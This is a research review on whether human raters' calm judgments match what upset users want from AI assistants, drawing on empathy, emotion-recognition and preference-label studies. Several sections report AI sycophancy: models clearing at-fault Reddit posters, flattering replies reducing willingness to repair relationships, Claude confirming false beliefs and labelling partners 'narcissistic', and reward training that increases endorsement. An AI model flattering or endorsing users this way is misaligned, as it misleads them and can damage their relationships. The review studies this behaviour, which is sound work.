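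For individual dialogues, the correlation between readers' and participants' scores was 0.32, so the readers' scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in the participants' scores. The readers also barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for the overall mark. The researchers had already rejected a quarter of the work for being too fast or self-contradictory.

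Such noisy ratings could never correlate strongly with anything. If alpha is roughly the share of one reader's score that other readers would also give, the corresponding share for an average of three readers is

3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

This average could correlate with any other measure at no more than about 0.52, the square root of 0.27. If the researchers used such averages, the observed correlation of 0.32 is about 62% of the maximum possible. A very large group of readers might therefore correlate with participants at around 0.6, well above the 0.32 observed for these readers.

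A reward model learns from a very large number of labels, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors that most readers share do not. Low agreement on single dialogues may therefore make reader ratings look worse than they are as training data. The experts who agreed with each other but not with the seekers are more worrying, because their errors may be shared.

The averages for whole chatbots were more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.97 between participants' and readers' ratings. But a single chatbot that both groups rated very differently from the rest can produce a correlation that high. The correlation between the two groups' rankings of the chatbots was 0.61, which could be due to chance. Readers can spot a chatbot that is much better or worse than the others, but raters of current assistants more often have the harder task of choosing between two competent replies.

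GPT-4, given the same dialogues and detailed instructions, reached a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' scores. The text therefore held more information than the readers extracted from it, so their poor results can't be due only to missing knowledge about the participants.

The participants were acting, which limits what we can conclude about people with real troubles. A participant assigned to be terrified about an operation was probably no more frightened than the person who only read the conversation. Their disagreement therefore came mostly from something other than a hot state, such as one of them having taken part in it. As with the married couples discussing a future coma, a good deal of error remains even when both people are calm.

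### Two readers of the same advice

A reader's own habits can affect a rating more than the text does. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 participants each rated five of them. Participants marked from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they would be satisfied to receive the advice, and rated the author's empathy in three other ways.

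For overall quality, differences between raters explained 28.6% of the variance (the spread in the scores), and differences between texts explained 19.1%. Raters also explained more of the variance than texts did in the other three ratings. The statistical model counted the gap between human and GPT-4 advice separately, so texts probably explained somewhat more than 19.1%, but still less than raters did.

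Some of this variation doesn't affect preference labels, because a generous rater is generous to both replies in a pair. People with a favourable view of AI, for example, gave higher marks on all four questions. The variance left after removing differences between raters and between texts does affect the labels. It combines one reader's particular reaction to one particular text with carelessness and chance. This remainder is 52.3% of the variance, while differences between texts account for 19.1%, so only about 27% of the variance in one reader's preference between two texts reflects a preference that readers share. If scores follow a bell curve, two readers would agree on the better of two texts about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The contractors who trained OpenAI's model agreed 72.6% of the time, but many of their tasks included one reply that was plainly wrong.

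A reader's personal reaction isn't necessarily a mistake. A woman whose husband once cheated on her might dislike advice to forgive, and would still dislike it the next day. Festor and colleagues can't separate such stable reactions from chance, because nobody rated the same text twice. Participants' self-rated empathy made no difference to their ratings, so choosing raters who describe themselves as empathic might change little.

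All the participants imagined that the advice was for them, as in the hypothetical choices about pigs' feet. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone needed empathy. They think people in acute need may judge such advice differently, and call for experiments that recruit such people or create the need.

### Naming the writer's emotion

To know how comforting a reply is, a rater has to recognise what the person asking feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether strangers can recognise a writer's feelings from social media posts. They collected 729 posts from 123 Americans, who had written them in the past year and ticked the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then ticked emotions for each post from the same list. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race,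 and the other three differed on at least two of these.

Agreement between the readers' majority view and the author's labels ranged from a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance, to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Averaged across emotions, matched readers identified 29% of those the authors had ticked, and readers from other groups identified 24%. When a matched group named an emotion, the author had ticked it 38% of the time, compared with 36% for other groups. The F1 score, which combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect reader, was 0.32 for matched readers and 0.28 for the others.

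The method partly explains the low scores. The list separates easily confused emotions, such as grief and sadness, so a reader who mixes up two of them counts as entirely wrong. The majority view also leaves out any emotion that only one of three readers notices, which makes readers look less perceptive than they may be individually.

The comparison between matched and unmatched readers avoids these problems because both groups used the same list and the same rule. Readers who shared an author's background did better, and the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it was small compared with what both groups missed. Demographic distance is therefore a real but minor cause of disagreement, at least for age, gender and race. Sharing a religion, a job or a similar family problem might help more, but the researchers didn't test that. Their result also doesn't contradict the finding that people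 project their own state onto others who resemble them, because recognising that a woman is sad is a different task from judging how much the sadness affects her.

The people who wrote the posts were not in a hot state when they chose their labels. Some of the posts were months old by then, and the writers were told to mark the emotions expressed in the post, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it. They may have been poor judges of their own earlier anger.

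### Hearing what came before

The writer also knows what happened before she wrote her message. If missing context explains much of the disagreement, giving readers more of the story should bring their ratings closer to hers.

Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested this directly with speech in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*. They recorded 28 people answering personal questions, such as what they would most regret not having told someone if they died that evening. After each group of questions, the speakers rated how calm or excited and how positive or negative they felt. Crowd workers then rated clips of about 12 seconds from the recordings on the same two scales. Some workers heard a speaker's clips in order, and others heard clips from all the speakers shuffled together.

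Workers who heard the clips in order, and so had more context, came closer to the speakers' own ratings than workers who heard them shuffled, but their average error was only 3% to 8% lower. They also agreed with each other slightly less, so a developer who chose the rating procedure with higher agreement would have chosen the less accurate one.

In this experiment, the context was only the last minute or two of talk and included nothing about the speaker's life. Context may matter much more in longer conversations with an assistant. Findings from *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset of users' own ratings of the empathy in their conversations with AI, fit this possibility. One poor turn was enough to lower a user's rating of the whole conversation substantially, and information about the conversation's context greatly improved automatic detection of how empathic users had found the AI. A rater who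 sees only the last reply doesn't know, for example, that the assistant forgot the user's sister's name ten minutes earlier.

### Wants before and after a conversation

Some of what affects a user's rating is settled before the assistant writes anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned each person to one or the other and told them which. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

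People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but they didn't find the conversation more empathic or enjoyable. But when the researchers used a language model to score the AI's messages, they found no difference in empathy between those sent to people who had wanted an AI and those sent to people who hadn't. A reader with the full transcript would probably also have scored the two sets alike, and missed a difference that mattered to the users.

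The participants also mispredicted what the conversations would be like. They rated each possible partner beforehand and their assigned partner afterwards. People who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, but those of them who had chosen a human rated the support they received 0.69 points lower than expected.

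These errors are about a conversation, not a hot state. Participants had the same experience in mind before and after, and the study didn't compare calm people with upset ones. The errors do show that what someone says they want before a conversation can rest on a mistaken forecast, as with the birth plans of women who didn't expect to need an epidural.

A preference stated after a conversation has a different weakness, because the conversation may have changed it. When asked whom they would choose for a future emotional experience, 70.1% of participants who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most participants had preferred the AI at the start, so the 45.5% figure shows how much five minutes with a stranger could change their preference.

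Shi and colleagues then ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned other topics, such as practical questions. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose an AI at the end, but this is only a correlation, since people who bring more feelings to a chatbot will receive more validation.

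An assistant's reply may also influence the considered standard that a user reports the next day. She may value patience more if reply B helped her through the night, or frankness more if reply A led to a satisfying quarrel. A cautious researcher would also ask similar users who had received no reply what they endorse, or ask her before any episode begins.

### How much is left for the hot state

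The table lists the explanations for disagreement that don't involve a hot state. Each study rules out some of them as the main cause, but not others.

| Explanation | Studies that exclude it as the main cause | Studies that leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Kumar and colleagues (seekers described their own troubles); Li and colleagues (authors wrote the posts) | Svikhnushina and Pu |
| Inflated self-reports | Svikhnushina and Pu (correlation ignores average scores); Li and colleagues (authors ticked emotions and gave no scores) | Kumar and colleagues |
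| Noise among readers | Kumar and colleagues, for the experts only | Svikhnushina and Pu; Festor and colleagues |
| Demographic distance | Li and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues; Svikhnushina and Pu |
| Missing context | None, though Jaiswal and colleagues found that a little more of it helps only slightly | All |

No single explanation accounts for every result, so several probably contribute. We can't confidently count the hot state as one of them based on the studies comparing ratings of support, because the people giving first-person ratings were recalling a past event, acting, or describing a trouble at a researcher's request.

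The speech recordings come closest to the comparison needed, in which the same judges assess calm people and people under strain. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded nearly all their speakers twice, once during final exams and once afterward. Listeners' errors about how calm or excited the speakers felt were 12% to 17% larger for the exam recordings. With shuffled clips, the average error was 2.03 points for recordings made during exams and 1.82 for those made afterward. With clips in order, it was 1.96 and 1.67. Errors about whether the speakers felt positive or negative were nearly the same in both periods.

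This is roughly what we would expect if calm listeners can tell what someone feels but misjudge how strongly they feel it. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers were studying the order of the clips and didn't test whether the difference between the two periods could be due to chance, and the speakers answered different questions in each period. The averages also don't show whether listeners underestimated or overestimated the stressed speakers' arousal. Listeners did rate the speakers as about equally aroused in both periods when the clips were shuffled (3.63 and 3.61). The listeners judged feelings and weren't asked which reply would help.

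Comparing raters with users can't isolate the effect of the hot state, since users differ from raters in everything the table lists. An experiment could isolate it by changing the raters' emotional state while keeping the messages and replies the same. A limited search of computer-science preprints found no such experiment, but one may exist in medical databases or journals on supportive communication, which the search didn't cover.

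Some studies come close to testing whether raters' moods change which reply they prefer. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers how raters' moods and tiredness affect the quality of their work in general. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes an experiment in which 517 people watched a film clip meant to make them happy, sad or neither, and then wrote about how they felt. That experiment manipulated the moods of writers, not raters. Researchers could show raters the same clips before they compare two replies, as a simple first test of whether sad raters choose differently from calm ones, though watching a sad film is very different from having a late-night quarrel.

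## Replies that take an angry user's side

Suppose a user writes at 1 a.m. only that her partner came home three hours late without calling. An assistant can validate her anger by telling her it is understandable. It can endorse her account by agreeing about what happened or who is to blame, for example by writing that her partner clearly doesn't respect her. It can also reframe the evening by suggesting another explanation, such as that his phone may have died. A calm rater who underestimates her anger could misjudge how much she wants each kind of reply.

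In *Sense or Sensibility?* (2018), Pauw, Sauter and colleagues compared how people evaluate emotional support, such as comfort and understanding, and cognitive support, such as help in seeing a situation differently. People preferred replies that included some emotional support, whatever the emotion. They strongly disliked purely cognitive support for anger and sadness, but not for worry and regret. Some of this evidence comes from people who only imagined the situations, so they were probably calmer than someone in the middle of a quarrel. If the cold-to-hot gap applies here, a person who is actually angry would dislike a reply that only reframes the situation even more than these participants did.

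People may also underestimate how much they will like comfort from an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and rate how much different kinds of support would matter in a conversation about it. People thinking of someone close to them rated emotional support 0.77 standard deviations higher than people thinking of a chatbot, but the two groups rated practical advice about the same. In another experiment, 391 people discussed such a situation with either a version of GPT-4o that agreed with their views or a neutral version. Those who talked to the agreeing version rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher, but the two groups again rated practical advice about the same. So people who say they mainly want advice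 from a chatbot may still feel better supported when it agrees with them.

### Flattery about imagined and real conflicts

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with users or flatters them more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often this happens in personal matters, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but eleven AI models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

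The researchers then ran two experiments on how people respond to such replies. In the first, 804 people each read one of four posts from the forum and imagined being its author. Half then read a reply saying they were not in the wrong, and half read one saying they were. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

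| What people rated | Imagined conflict | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| How far they had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

The flattering reply gained 0.18 less when people discussed their own conflicts. It should have gained more if calm people underestimated how much someone likes being told she is right. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 less to 0.2 more.

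This comparison can't test the hot-cold empathy gap, because neither group was in a hot state. People in the second experiment recalled conflicts that were over, and the researchers had steered them towards low-stakes ones to avoid distressing them. The experiments also differed in other ways. One group read a fixed text and the other had a conversation. Reddit readers had blamed the author in the imagined conflicts, while the recalled conflicts were more ambiguous. Like the people who imagined having to eat pigs' feet, people in the first experiment rated the reply as if it were addressed to them, rather than predicting what somebody else would like.

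The experiments do show that people can enjoy a reply that takes their side even when they are not in a hot state. The Reddit posts are the clearest example. Neither the commenters nor the participants were involved in the conflicts, but the commenters judged who was wrong, while the participants imagined being the author. The commenters blamed the author, and the participants gave higher ratings to replies that cleared the author. The two groups differ in other respects, and a top comment is only the most popular verdict. Still, a rater who imagines being the user may favor endorsement for the same reason, even if he would have blamed her if asked who was at fault.

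The flattering reply changed people's judgment of who was right about twice as much when the conflict was imaginary as when it was real, a difference too large to be due to chance. People who were in a quarrel have their own memories of it, which probably limits how far a reply can persuade them. Someone who has only read a few paragraphs about a quarrel, as a rater has, has much less to go on, so a confident reply could shape a rater's view of the quarrel before they decide how good the reply is.

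### Reward for agreement or penalty for blame

Both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared a flattering reply with one that blamed the participant. People may have rated the flattering reply higher because they enjoyed it, or because they disliked the other one. Flattered participants also believed more strongly that they were in the right. The flattery may have caused this difference, or the blame may have lowered the comparison group's opinion of themselves.

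Other experiments suggest that dislike of blame explains part of the result. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the flattering AI with a neutral one. A single conversation with the flattering AI didn't lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had participants discuss their opinions with an AI that had one of four personas. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. But an ordinary assistant with no persona did about as well as the flattering ones. This suggests that an assistant loses more approval by withholding agreement than it gains by adding more. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to agreement, because ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal.

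The most direct evidence about what users choose comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three AIs. One AI was flattering, one was neutral and one challenged their views, and they appeared unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of people picked the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

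These choices are close to preference labels from the users themselves, because each person compared the AIs on a problem of their own. We don't know how well a rater would have predicted them, since nobody else read the conversations and picked an AI. The remaining 45.4% preferred one of the other two AIs. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, found a similar division. Some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or behaved like a "yes man", while others valued having somewhere to vent, often because they had little support from people around them. So a rater who assumes that everyone with a grievance wants agreement will also misjudge many users.

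### Telling comfort from agreement

A reply that takes a user's side usually sounds warm too, so the flattery experiments can't separate a wish for agreement from a wish for comfort. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, developed a measure that keeps them apart. Working with a clinical psychologist, they defined nine behaviors in supportive replies and grouped them into three kinds:

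- Soothe covers comfort. It includes validation, calming the person down and affirming her worth.
- Reframe covers help in seeing the situation differently, such as suggesting another explanation, describing a general psychological pattern or gently questioning whom she blames.
- Endorse covers agreement with her view of other people's motives or faults, and language that raises the emotional temperature.

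For each behavior, a judge first decides whether it is present and then rates its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers' example of validation is "it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated". Their example of strong endorsement is "They clearly don't respect you", which states another person's attitude as a fact when the judge knows only the user's side. Comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated across replies (a correlation of 0.04).

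The team collected about 3,000 Reddit posts, half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once prompted to be the writer's close friend, once prompted to be the writer's licensed therapist, and once with no assigned role. Two other AI models scored the replies, and two raters trained in counseling scored 60 replies to check the models' scores. The researchers also had 94 American adults without special training each read one post and its three replies. These participants weren't told that an AI had written the replies or which instruction had produced each one.

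| Result | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each behavior appeared in replies | 80–93% | 68–85% | 19–40% |
| Friend prompt, compared with no prompt (standard deviations) | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist prompt, compared with no prompt (standard deviations) | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
| Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay readers noticed it when both trained raters had | 86% | 67% | 60% |
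| Lay readers marked it absent when both trained raters had | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The friend and therapist prompts both made replies more comforting, but the friend prompt made the model agree with users more and the therapist prompt made it agree less. Most of this difference came from statements about other people's motives and faults, and very little came from emotional language. Replies to venting posts endorsed users more than replies to requests for advice did, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the friend prompt had a larger effect on them. An angry user who writes to complain is therefore especially likely to receive endorsement, particularly if she has told the assistant to act like a friend.

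The researchers took a majority vote of about three lay readers per reply, and these majorities noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. The trained raters agreed with each other only weakly about endorsement, so their marks are a shaky standard, but instances that both of them marked should be among the clearest. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay readers did only a little better at noticing reframing, so endorsement stands out less on this measure than the researchers' emphasis on it suggests. But individual lay readers agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about the other two. Their reliability was 0.08 for endorsement and nearly 0.3 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

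One likely reason raters miss that a reply takes the user's side is that they know only what the user wrote. If she describes a selfish partner, "they clearly don't respect you" can look like a fair summary unless the rater remembers that he hasn't heard from the partner. Users miss it too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

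The lay readers also rated the three kinds of reply as similarly helpful, averaging 2.73 with no prompt, 2.87 with the friend prompt and 2.78 with the therapist prompt on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers conclude that developers can't rely on such ratings to reveal endorsement. These averages don't reveal it, but readers may still care about endorsement. The friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so even readers who liked endorsement would have rated them about the same. The researchers also treated ratings less than half a point apart as equivalent. Readers rated the friend's replies 0.26 points more desirable than the therapist's, which could be chance, but if the difference is real, a reward model with enough labels could learn it.

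Lay readers in Chi and colleagues' study didn't clearly favor endorsement and often failed to notice it. If raters who train assistants are similar, their labels will do little to discourage it. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their readers judged replies to other people's posts, so the study doesn't show whether the posters themselves would have liked endorsement more.

### How much preference labels reward agreement

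Developers' own datasets show what raters have chosen in practice. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, which trains its own assistants, analyzed three large sets of preference labels. An AI grader judged whether the user's claims were valid and scored how strongly each reply agreed with them, from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The researchers call agreeable replies "validating", but their scale measures agreement with claims, which is closer to endorsement than to validation of feelings.

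For a dataset from Anthropic, crowd workers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, voted on replies there. Annotators from five countries compared replies for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. For each dataset, the table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

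| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claim about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claim about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. Leaving out the ties, raters picked the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. A reward model that learned only from these pairs would score the more agreeable reply higher by

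ln(28.4 / 19.8) ≈ 0.36

which is about a quarter of the gap it would learn if eight raters in ten preferred one reply. The Anthropic data give almost the same figure, and Community Alignment gives about 0.10. Much of the preference also appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when a user's factual claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches assistants to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

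The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the category most relevant to the furious user. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred replies that agreed with such claims. Crowd workers standing in for the user preferred them only slightly, and annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that didn't agree. As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data.

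We would expect this pattern if calm raters tend to underestimate how much angry users want to hear that they are right about their own quarrels, and if the error grows with the stakes. But many visitors to Chatbot Arena are there to test models and may have no quarrel in mind. The three datasets also contain different messages and replies, and nobody recorded what state the users were in. Users who seemed closed to disagreement preferred agreement more strongly, as angry users might, but calm people can be closed to disagreement too.

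In a separate test at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model did little to encourage or discourage replies that take over a user's judgment, for example by confirming a doubtful belief or telling her what to do. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment.

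### When some users want agreement

Users who want an assistant to agree with everything can change how it answers everyone else, even if they are a minority. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with users simulated by another AI model, using the simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from zero to half, and then tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts, half by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

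For every ten percentage points that the share of these users rose, the models endorsed at-fault authors three to four percentage points more often. With no such users in training, the Qwen model's behavior hardly changed. The models could have become worse at recognizing who was at fault, or they could have recognized it as well as before and endorsed people more readily. The researchers separated these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of blameless authors whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault authors whom it endorses, and let z turn each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

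d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model tells the two groups apart, and

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. Before training, the model endorsed 61% of blameless authors and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of users who wanted agreement from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Starting from the untrained model's values, these changes imply that it would endorse about 79% of blameless authors and half of the at-fault ones. It could still tell the groups apart, but it was now much readier to tell anyone that they had done nothing wrong.

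When at-fault authors asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 when they made no request. The request seems to have had little effect because the model couldn't tell during training which users wanted agreement, so it learned one policy for all of them. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model endorsed users who wanted agreement almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and mostly became stricter with others.

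The users in this experiment were simulated, the model was small, and the training conversations were in Chinese while the tests were in English. If the result carries over, though, it complicates replacing calm raters with the users themselves. Ratings from users in hot states would accurately record what they want in the moment, but training on those ratings could make the assistant agree more readily with a calm user who asks whether she owes her partner an apology.

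Training models to comfort users can have a similar side effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on factual questions. The warmer models made more errors and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Errors increased most when users said they were sad, by 11.9 percentage points compared with 7.4 when they mentioned no feelings. Anger made no significant difference to the increase. Factual questions are very different from quarrels, but the result suggests that hurt users may be more exposed to this effect than angry ones. A developer who only wants a model to validate users' feelings could also make it more likely to endorse their views.

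### When users regret it and when they don't

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations suggests that whether users later notice and complain about a harmful endorsement depends on what the assistant agreed to. Many of the users who sent messages drafted by Claude told it that they regretted them. In about 50 other cases, users had come to hold false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as that the police were watching them or that someone secretly loved them. Some of these users went on to send confrontational messages or end relationships. Most of them still held the belief and didn't express regret.

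User ratings of Claude show the same difference. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those in which someone adopted a false belief received a thumbs-up more often than average. Those in which someone acted against their own values received one much less often, probably because the researchers identified many of these conversations by the regret users expressed.

A user who sends her partner a furious message soon sees the reaction, but if an assistant only tells her that her partner is a narcissist, nothing may happen the next day to make her doubt it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Claude sometimes called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one person's account, and users rarely pushed back.

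Asking an angry user about the reply again once she is calm may not reveal the problem. If she still thinks the next morning that her partner despises her, she will approve of the reply again, and a researcher will find no conflict between her two answers.

Many of the false beliefs in these cases involved persecution or spiritual missions, and these users may have been ill, which is different from being angry. The researchers used an AI model to find and summarize the conversations, and they acknowledge that some of its summaries were inaccurate. Such conversations are also rare. The model identified a user who had adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,000, and a user who had acted against their values in about one in 5,500. The true rates are probably higher because users don't always tell Claude what happened.

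In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, participants showed little sign of tiring of agreement. Over 12 conversations about personal matters, those with the flattering AI felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one did, and this difference grew with time. They also found the conversations more helpful. At the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. They were unlikely to blame the AI for this, since they were comparing it favorably with the people around them.

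### Users who are tempted

There is very little research on how people judge an assistant's replies when they are about to drink again, chase a gambling loss or binge. No study discussed here had people rate replies during a craving, or had raters predict what a person with a craving would prefer. The evidence on craving comes from experiments in which people made choices about cigarettes or buprenorphine and weren't seeking advice.

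The closest evidence is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which participants discussed questionable things they were considering or had already done. Some topics concerned other people, such as ending a friendship, and others concerned the participant's own habits, such as neglecting sleep or relying on unhealthy ways to cope. Participants with the flattering AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. This is worrying if the advice supports a bad habit, but the reported effects combine all the topics, so we can't tell whether it happened with habits in particular. The study also set the time of the discussions, so participants probably weren't feeling the temptation then.

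Cheng and colleagues tested models on more than 6,000 statements from a Reddit advice forum in which people described doing something that might harm themselves or others. When the models took a clear position, they affirmed the action 47% of the time on average. Some of the statements concerned self-harm or irresponsible behavior, but the researchers didn't look separately at people resisting a temptation, and they didn't ask anyone how they would have felt about the replies.

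Raters' errors should be easier to measure with tempted users than with angry ones. An angry user may be right about her partner, so agreeing with her isn't always a mistake. But if a man calmly tells an assistant that he wants to stop gambling and later writes that one last bet would do no harm, a rater who prefers a reply that agrees with him is going against the standard he set for himself. A rater who prefers a reply that tells him to wait may still misjudge how hard waiting is.

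## Raters who are themselves distressed or tired

A rater may be distressed after a morning spent reading accounts of child abuse, or tired after judging two hundred pairs of replies in a long shift. Neither state necessarily helps him understand an upset user better than a rested colleague would. In Nordgren's experiments, people judged others more kindly only when they shared the same state, and a rater worn out by violent material doesn't share the state of a user who is furious with a partner. His distress or fatigue could change his labels without making them more accurate.

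### The strained-rater hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) define a rater state shift as a systematic and lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. Their paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argues that such shifts could affect how assistants talk to people in distress. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models using preference labels and a reward model.) The paper suggests that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, echo her emotion and stay with it for a long time before suggesting anything else.

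Suppose a rested rater likes a reply that tells the 1 a.m. user her anger makes sense and then suggests leaving the phone in another room. A strained rater might prefer one that spends three paragraphs on how much it hurts to be treated that way and mentions the phone in the last line, if at all. Neither reply has to blame the partner. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish their idea from sycophancy because the strained rater would favour comfort whether or not the reply endorsed the user's beliefs. The two may be harder to separate in a trained assistant, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer also agreed more often with mistaken users.

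The hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters, and they accept that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who rank replies. They base the idea partly on the theory that people treat their current feelings as information about whatever they are judging, so a distressed rater may think a soothing reply is better because it soothes him. They also draw on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. But that theory concerns what distressed people want for themselves, and a rater chooses a reply for a stranger. For it to apply, he would also have to use his own reaction to judge how the stranger would react, as people do in the dual judgment model.

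Strain could affect raters' rankings in two ways. Raters who also label harmful content for the same contractor might carry the strain of that work into ranking replies, in which case their preferences should change after spells of labelling. Ranking itself might also upset them, because some of the messages describe abuse, self-harm or violence. Their preferences should then drift within a session as the share of disturbing messages rises.

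### What the hypothesis predicts

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters are exposed to disturbing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Assistants show the pattern most when users write about trauma, loneliness or loss, and least when users ask neutral factual questions.
- Assistants whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional messages and least on neutral ones.
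- Assistants that learned from strained raters validate more and redirect less when a user is distressed than other assistants do.
- When a message is on the borderline between a safety risk and a plea for support, such as a hint of suicidal thoughts, these assistants engage supportively more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and only a company with records of individual raters could check it. The other four concern assistants' behavior, which could have other causes. A developer may want its assistant to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly. The assistant's system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation) may also change how it responds to distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their predictions with a simple alternative in which training makes an assistant equally warm about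 everything. That alternative is easy to rule out, because a sensible developer wouldn't aim for it. They acknowledge that finding the predicted pattern would not show that strained raters caused it.

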